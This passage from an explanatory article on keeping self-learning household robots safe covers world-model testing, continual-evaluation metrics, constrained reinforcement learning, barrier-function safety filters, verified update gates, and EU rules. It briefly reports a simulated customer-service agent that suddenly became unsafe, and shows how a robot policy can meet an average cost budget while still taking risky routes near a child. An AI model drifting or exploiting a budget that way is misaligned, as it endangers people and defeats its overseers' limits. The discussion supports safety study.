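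Quevedo and colleagues tested this method, later named WorldGym, by using it to predict OpenVLA's success in the LIBERO simulator. They had trained the world model partly on OpenVLA's rollouts, so the policy's movements were familiar. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's commands to create movements unlike those in the training data.

| Success (%) | In the simulator | Predicted by the world model |
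|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91 | 69 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72 | 56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56 | 28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47 | 16 |
| OpenVLA with slight noise, all tasks | 9 | 50 |
| OpenVLA with medium noise, all tasks | 6 | 28 |
| OpenVLA with strong noise, all tasks | 0 | 12 |

The world model underestimated success for familiar movements and greatly overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues suggest the model is more likely to predict success wrongly when commands are unlike its training data.

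They also report that the world model preserved rankings. This is true within the first four rows and within the last three, but not between the two groups. OpenVLA without noise averaged 66.5 per cent in the simulator and 42 per cent in the world model. With slight noise, it scored 9 per cent in the simulator, but the world model predicted 50 per cent. The predictions are uncertain enough that the reversal could be chance, but the world model still failed to predict a real gap of 57 points, so a manufacturer that relied on it could have released the broken policy.

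Errors like this matter most for robots that keep learning, because each update may introduce movements that the world model has never seen, and its predictions for those movements are too optimistic. Training the world model on recordings of the new movements should help, but a robot would first have to perform them.

Quevedo and colleagues also tried simple gripper movements from real starting images. The generated arm followed the commands closely, even though the training data did not contain those sequences. Contact with objects was less realistic: in one video an orange disappeared, and in another an object turned into a different one. The model was small and was trained for five days on two data-centre chips, so larger video models may make fewer such errors.

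### Behaviour after further learning

RoboART and WorldGym can test next month's policy only once it exists. Forecasting its behaviour today would also require predicting which recordings the robots will collect and how training on those recordings will change the policy. The recordings depend on what the robots and the families do in the meantime.

Researchers have made forecasts of this kind in narrow cases. Luo and colleagues did so for their cube-stacking robot, but they had only one task and already knew how their judge would score each kind of result. The gradient formula for forgetting covers only one small training step, while an update may take thousands.

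Extrapolating from earlier tests is risky too. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that suddenly became unsafe, and a trend line through its early results would not have predicted the change.

Updating the policy can also make an existing failure detector unreliable. The detector was trained on the old network's activations, and the new weights may produce different activations in the same situation. Its conformal threshold was also set using the old policy's rollouts. Refitting is quick and cheap, since VLA-TuG trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card and labelling costs roughly a cent per failed rollout. Collecting enough rollouts from the new policy, including failures, before it is deployed in homes is harder.

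Without a general forecast, the practical alternative is to repeat the same tests throughout the robot's working life. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate robots that keep changing. They argue for evaluating a robot as it changes instead of testing a single version, and they propose four measures: adaptation rate, forgetting rate, transient cost and safety-regression rate.

The invented results below show one way to calculate such measures. After the family moves its glasses to a new cupboard, the manufacturer updates the robot three times.

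| Successes in 100 attempts (invented) | Just after the move | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a glass in the new cupboard | 20 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Stacking bowls | 90 | 88 | 84 | 78 |
| Stopping for a dummy hand | 98 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

The robot adapts to the new cupboard at (85 − 20)/3 ≈ 22 points per update. It forgets how to stack bowls at (90 − 78)/3 = 4 points per update, a measure much like backward transfer with the sign reversed. The transient cost is the number of extra failures before the robot has adapted. If it handles 100 glasses between tests, it fails 65 + 30 + 5 = 100 more times than if it had succeeded 85 per cent of the time from the start. The safety regression is 8 points, nearly all of it from the last update.

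The last row shows why testing has to continue after good results. A manufacturer that stopped testing after the second update would have seen a drop of only one point, which could easily be chance. Detecting rare failures also takes many more attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure, and they need to repeat the test after each update.

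Experience memory makes tests harder to schedule because a new note can change the robot's behaviour after any chore. Testing only after the manufacturer's updates could miss a change that begins a day later.

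## Limiting what a learning robot may do and change

Repeated tests can show a manufacturer that a change has made its robot less safe. Engineers can also set limits beforehand. Some restrict the robot's movements, whatever its policy has learned, and others restrict which changes may be made to its policy or memory.

### A safety budget in training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot collects costs as well as rewards, and training has to keep the expected cost within a budget *d*:

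maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

For the kitchen robot, the cost *c* might be 1 for each step in which its hand moves fast within 30 centimetres of a person. A common training method multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the policy's cost is over a set budget and lowers it while the cost is under, so engineers choose the budget instead of guessing how much reward to subtract for each near miss.

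The budget limits only the average cost. Suppose the toddler is near the cupboard on every job. If we ignore the discount γ, the direct route earns a reward of 10 at an average cost of 0.5, while a detour earns 8 at no cost. With d = 0.1, the best policy takes the direct route one time in five. If the toddler is there on only one job in 100, always taking the direct route has an average cost of 0.005 per job, so the policy can take it every time, even when the toddler is there, and stay within budget. To prevent this, engineers would need a separate budget for jobs with a person nearby.

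Training also requires a way to measure the cost. A simulator tracks the position of its simulated person, but with a physical robot a sensor or an observer has to record each near miss. After training, the policy has only its usual inputs, so it must still recognise a person in the family's low evening sun.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

A control barrier function limits the robot's movements while it is in use. It is a function h(x) of the state *x*, which here includes the positions of the robot and the people near it. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Engineers require

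dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

so *h* may fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and always meets this condition, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

Suppose *h* is the distance in metres between the robot's hand and the nearest person, minus 0.3, and α is 2 per second. If the person stands still, the condition sets these limits:

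| Distance to person | h | Limit on the hand's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.5 | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | No approach |
| 0.25 m | −0.05 | Retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster |

A program called a safety filter applies the condition to each command u_policy from the policy. It finds the closest command *u* that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

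A command that already meets the condition passes through unchanged.

The filter must account for how fast the person is moving. Suppose the toddler is 0.4 metres from the hand and walking towards it at 0.5 metres per second. If the filter lets the gap close at no more than 0.2 metres per second at that distance, the hand must retreat at 0.3 metres per second or faster. A filter that treated the toddler as stationary would let the hand advance, and the gap could close at up to 0.7 metres per second. If the toddler runs faster than the arm can retreat, there may be no command that meets the condition.

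Constrained reinforcement learning needs a record of where people are during training. The filter needs that information the whole time the robot is in use, but it doesn't require the policy to have learned anything about people.

### Filters on simulated and physical robots

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put such a filter on π0.5 without retraining it. The software maps the space around the robot and solves Poisson's equation on the map, which gives a smooth function *h* that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. On their physical arm, the filter ran 150 times a second and the policy produced a new chunk of 16 commands ten times a second, so the filter could react during a chunk.

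They tested it on LIBERO tasks with added obstacles, with 1,600 simulated rollouts per method. The comparison filter protects only the robot's hand.

| Share of rollouts (%) | π0.5 alone | With hand-only filter | With full-body filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| Task completed | 49.1 | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| Task completed without collision | 18.3 | 54.4 | 52.1 |

The full-body filter prevented the most collisions, but the robot completed no more tasks safely with it than with the simpler filter. On the Object tasks, overall success fell from 49.5 per cent without a filter to 39.0 per cent with the full-body filter. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the robot sometimes strayed from its path and then tried to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. The filter also needs data on the shape of whatever the robot is carrying. Without that data,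 the share of collision-free rollouts fell to 76.7 per cent.

In the one continuous trial reported on the physical arm, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The safety function stayed positive throughout. This shows the calculations can keep up with a moving person, but one trial is far too few to estimate how often the filter would fail.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more trials on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches, and the filter kept its tool at least 5 centimetres from the other. In 12 rounds from two standing positions, the robot operated the target switch 10 times and never the wrong one. In a separate simulated task, operators completed 9 of 9 runs safely with the filter and 5 of 9 without it. Chance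 alone would produce a result this one-sided in about one of eight such comparisons.

A person steered the G1 with a virtual-reality headset, so the experiment tested the filter but not a learned policy. The software built its map only once, before the arms moved. That is reasonable for switches on a wall, but the map would not include a toddler who walked in afterwards.

Both filters limit where the robot moves, so neither would stop it from handing the toddler a drinking glass instead of the plastic cup, a mistake that involves no collision.

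*CBF-RL* (2025) builds the barrier into training by filtering the actions the policy tries and rewarding safe ones. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a filter running, which saves computing during use. However, the safe behaviour is then stored in the policy's weights, so later training could erase it but would not affect a separate filter.

### Five limits on change

Nguyen and colleagues group the existing ways of limiting a robot's changes into five layers. An update has to pass four checks, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, and people keep control of the whole process.

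The first check, called a trust region, limits the size of an update. A small change is easier to reverse, and its effects are easier to trace. But a limit on the average change can still allow a large change in a rare situation. If an update moves the hand's target by an average of 1 millimetre over 1,000 recorded situations, it could leave the target unchanged in 999 of them and move it by a metre in the last, which could be the one where a toddler is present. Nguyen and colleagues suggest allowing only smaller updates when the robot's predictions are uncertain, for instance after a technician has replaced its gripper.

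The updated policy then runs in a simulator or a world model before it reaches the robot. This check rejects some bad updates without damaging real objects. However, Quevedo and colleagues found that a world model may overestimate how well a movement will work if its training data did not include that movement.

The next check, which Nguyen and colleagues call monotonicity, protects safety skills. An update may not reduce the robot's performance on a fixed list of safety measures, such as stopping for a hand, however much it improves other jobs. To their knowledge, no humanoid system yet explicitly enforces this rule. It would address cases where a robot loses a rare safeguard while its average success rises.

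The choice of baseline matters in such a rule. Suppose the manufacturer compares each version with the one before and tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points to allow for chance. Ten updates could then reduce the stopping rate from 98 to 78 per cent, even if each one passed the check. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this gradual loss.

The fourth check compares the robot's goals with what its users and operators intended. This check matters most when software has written the reward or chosen the practice tasks, because there may be no one who has read them.

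The last layer lets people pause learning, roll the robot back to an earlier version and protect some components, such as a tested walking controller, from any change. It is the only one of the five layers that still works after a bad update has reached the robot. Rollback requires the manufacturer to keep the old weights together with the memory and software that ran with them. Rollback can't undo wear to the robot's body.

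Nguyen and colleagues add a physical safeguard for humanoids beneath these layers, called SafeFall. It predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and moves the robot into a protective posture. It has worked on a full-size humanoid in falls at 3 metres per second. SafeFall limits damage to the robot but may not protect a child beneath it.

### When the body model is out of date

A simulated check uses a model of the robot's body as well as a model of the kitchen. Suppose a glass weighs 3 newtons and the robot holds it between two fingertips. The grip force *F* must satisfy

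F ≥ 3 / (2μ)

where μ is the friction between rubber and glass. With new rubber, let μ be 0.8, so 1.9 newtons is enough. Once the rubber has worn smooth and μ has fallen to 0.4, the robot needs 3.75 newtons. An update that lowers the grip to 2.5 newtons, perhaps to handle glasses more gently, would succeed every time in a simulator that still uses the old friction. In the family's kitchen, the robot would drop every glass.

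The same error can affect a safety filter. If a bent wrist puts the hand 2 centimetres further forward than the software calculates, a calculated clearance of 5 centimetres is really 3. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a drifting body model to the four pathways of misevolution that Shao and colleagues found in software agents. They also point out that an out-of-date body model can undermine every other safety mechanism.

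A manufacturer could check for this problem by running the current policy in the simulator and comparing the results with recent recordings. If the robot drops glasses in the kitchen but never in the simulator, the simulator is not a sound basis for approving an update to the robot's grip.

### Verified updates in ROBO-COP

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested an update gate on robot arms. In their system, ROBO-COP, a vision-language model writes short programs that combine scripted movements with calls to π0.5. Other models split each attempt into skills, such as picking up a cup, and keep the successful skills as training data, even if the attempt as a whole failed.

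A language model reviews these data and decides whether training is worthwhile. If so, the system trains a new version from the pretrained network and tries it out during ordinary work, with the old policy as a fallback. It adopts the new version only if

task success ≥ b − δ_task

r_new(s) ≥ r_old(s) − δ_skill for each skill *s* that an earlier update added

where *b* is the old policy's recent success rate, *r* is the share of calls to a skill that finish, and each δ is a small tolerance. The second condition applies only to skills with enough data. A language model must also judge that the new version has improved the skills it was trained for. If the new version gets too few calls to assess, the system discards it.

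Zhang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on ten simulated tasks. One never changed the policy's weights, and the other trained every 30 attempts and used each new version without verifying it. After 100 attempts at each task, they froze all three systems and tested them from 50 new starting positions per task.

| | Average success (%) | Gain over frozen policy (points) |
|---|---|---|
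| Frozen policy | 64.8 | – |
| Updates on a fixed schedule, unverified | 65.8 | 1.0 |
| ROBO-COP | 73.8 | 9.0 |

ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidate updates. It rejected the first candidate on four tasks, and on three of those the fixed schedule did worse than the frozen policy. This suggests that the gate stopped harmful updates.

Updates do not explain all of the 9 points. ROBO-COP did better by an average of 11.3 points on the six tasks where it adopted an update, but also by 5.5 points on the four where it ended up keeping the original policy. On those four, the systems differed only in the memories and experience they had collected, so differences in memory or chance must explain the gain. The fixed schedule differed from ROBO-COP both in when it trained and in whether it verified the result, so the comparison does not isolate the value of verification.

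The gate also did not prevent every drop in performance. On the three tasks that π0.5 can do without help, ROBO-COP succeeded in 80.0 per cent of tests and the frozen system in 89.3 per cent, although ROBO-COP had adopted updates on two of the three tasks.

In physical tests on three tasks, average success rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent, and the whole increase came from one task:

| Physical task | ROBO-COP's decision | Frozen policy, successes in 20 | ROBO-COP, successes in 20 |
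|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Trained, rejected the update | 8 | 8 |
| Lidded pot | Trained, adopted the update | 7 | 14 |
| Mustard and carrots | Did not train | 8 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues then forced an update on the mustard task and used it without verification. Successes fell from 8 to 4 out of 20. ROBO-COP had decided against training there, so the gate had never tested this update, and the result supports the decision to wait more than it supports the gate. With so few tests, chance would produce a gap as large as 8 to 4 about 30 per cent of the time, and one as large as the rise from 7 to 14 about 6 per cent of the time.

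ROBO-COP also shows why restoring old weights may not complete a rollback. While testing a candidate policy, the system stores advice based on the candidate's failures, such as advice to grasp a red block with a scripted movement. If the old policy is restored, the system could follow that advice and avoid a grasp that the old policy does well. ROBO-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each decision about a candidate, so that later attempts can test it again.

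### How many attempts an acceptance test needs

The physical version of ROBO-COP judged each candidate on ten attempts. If a robot's present policy succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a simpler gate that requires only at least 4 successes in 10 would reject an equally good candidate 38 per cent of the time and accept one half as good 12 per cent of the time. ROBO-COP also checks individual skills, which gives it more information, but ten attempts are still very few.

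The number of attempts *n* needed per version depends on the size of the fall that the test should detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 95 to 90 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430 attempts with each version. At two minutes per attempt, including resetting the scene, the 860 attempts would take about 29 hours of robot time for a single skill. Detecting a fall from 95 to 94 per cent would take about 8,100 attempts per version.

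Testing many skills also produces false alarms. At this significance level, each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of indicating a fall when nothing has changed. With 20 independent skills, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. A manufacturer that rejected every update with an apparent fall would therefore discard many good ones. If the temporary loss in F4R's cup test was real, this policy might also block a series of updates that would lead to improvement after an initial loss.

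Safety skills should fail so rarely that testers may see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p*, with 95 per cent confidence, of about

p ≤ 3/n

The humanoid never operated the wrong switch in 12 rounds, so this limit is 25 per cent (22 per cent by the exact formula). The experiment therefore can't rule out an error rate of one in five rounds. To show that the kitchen robot fails to stop for a hand in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, testers would need 3,000 attempts without a failure. If it failed once, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and they would need 4,700 attempts in total.

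Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If someone reaches into the robot's workspace ten times a day, that rate means between three and four failures a year in one home. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble that home. Three thousand attempts with the same dummy hand under laboratory lights do not show how the robot would react to a toddler in a dark sleeve.

ROBO-COP reduces the burden of testing by trying candidates during ordinary work, which is acceptable when the worst result is a dropped cup. Tests of whether a new version still stops for a child need to use dummies, simulation or both, rather than a real child.

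### European rules on self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), replaces a 2006 directive. According to IBF Solutions, it applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction moved the date from 14 January.

A European Parliament summary of the regulation lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess before sale. Two of them concern machine learning, for which the regulation uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. The part of the robot that stops it for a person would fall within these categories if it learned, but a policy that only decides where to put the glasses might not.

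Annex III of the regulation requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that can be foreseen from how the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must not make a self-evolving machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. These requirements do not specify how many tests to run or what failure rate is acceptable.

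Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't explicitly define its central phrase, "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase may cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also networks that learned during development and then stayed fixed. On the wider reading, a fixed network that recognises people and triggers the stop would need an outside assessment.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has rules for systems that keep learning. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems of this kind to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes that the developer of a learning system determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A robot maker might, for example, specify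 that updates may vary the grip force between 1 and 8 newtons but may not change the stopping distance.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. This exempts machinery from the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems, so in principle a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. For other products in that annex, high-risk duties still apply but start 12 months later than planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide.

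The AI Act's exemption for planned changes therefore no longer applies directly to a robot that counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation similarly excludes planned changes by defining a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. Because the definition excludes planned changes, manufacturers have a reason to describe a robot's future learning broadly, but assessors can test only the changes that the description makes specific.

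Home robots might also fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU directives on electrical or radio equipment already cover. A humanoid that empties dishwashers could arguably be such an appliance. None of these rules apply to Tau's cleaning service in California.

### Standards for robots that balance

Technical standards turn general legal duties into designs and tests. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that do household jobs. In 2025 an ISO group began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance.

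Cutting the power to an arm on a fixed base usually stops it in place, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A standard for humanoids therefore has to specify how the robot reaches a stable position before it shuts down. The new project covers industrial robots, so it would not by itself set requirements for humanoids in homes.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on standards lags behind the technology. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, October 2026) reported that companies expected humanoids to work without fences within 18 months, although the standards were far from ready.

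A standard for balance would not settle how to certify a robot that keeps learning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot-safety standards assume behaviour is fixed before deployment. There is no clear procedure for recertifying the robot as it changes, and no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a behaviour the robot had developed by itself injured someone.

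### Fixed releases and faster learning

The main argument for fixed, certified releases is the burden of testing. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a robot that changes every night would need new tests every day. Fixed releases also make accidents easier to investigate, because investigators know which weights were running. When thousands of robots receive the same update, a fault that appears in one home may appear in all of them.

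But a fixed policy doesn't stay equally safe. After the robot is certified, its fingertips wear, the family moves its furniture and the toddler learns to climb, so the certificate goes out of date. Known faults also last longer when they can't be corrected until the next release. If a fault spoils 2 per cent of jobs and the robot does ten a day, a family would see about 17 failures during a twelve-week wait, compared with one or two if the manufacturer could correct the fault within a week.

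Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues for faster learning. Homes contain children, pets, clutter and changing light, so Cass thinks robots must learn from every unexpected situation and failure. He estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind autonomous vehicles in the systems for doing this. His company has a commercial interest in such data, but his argument is still a good reason to collect and study every failure. A manufacturer can do that without sending new weights to the robot the same day.

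The two approaches are compatible if different parts of the robot change at different speeds. The robot could update its record of where the glasses are after one correction, in a memory that the family can read and delete. It could receive new weights for household jobs after some weeks of testing. The stop function, the safety filter and the walking controller could stay fixed until an outside body had assessed a new version. The EU's rules encourage this division because the outside assessment they require applies to learning systems that ensure safety functions.

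This arrangement works only if the fixed parts remain adequate for the policy they restrain. Practice often makes a robot faster, as RECAP did with espresso making. If a certified stop takes 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres before it halts, and a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres. The manufacturer would have to test the stop function again with the faster policy, or fix the robot's top speed and give up some of the speed gained from practice.
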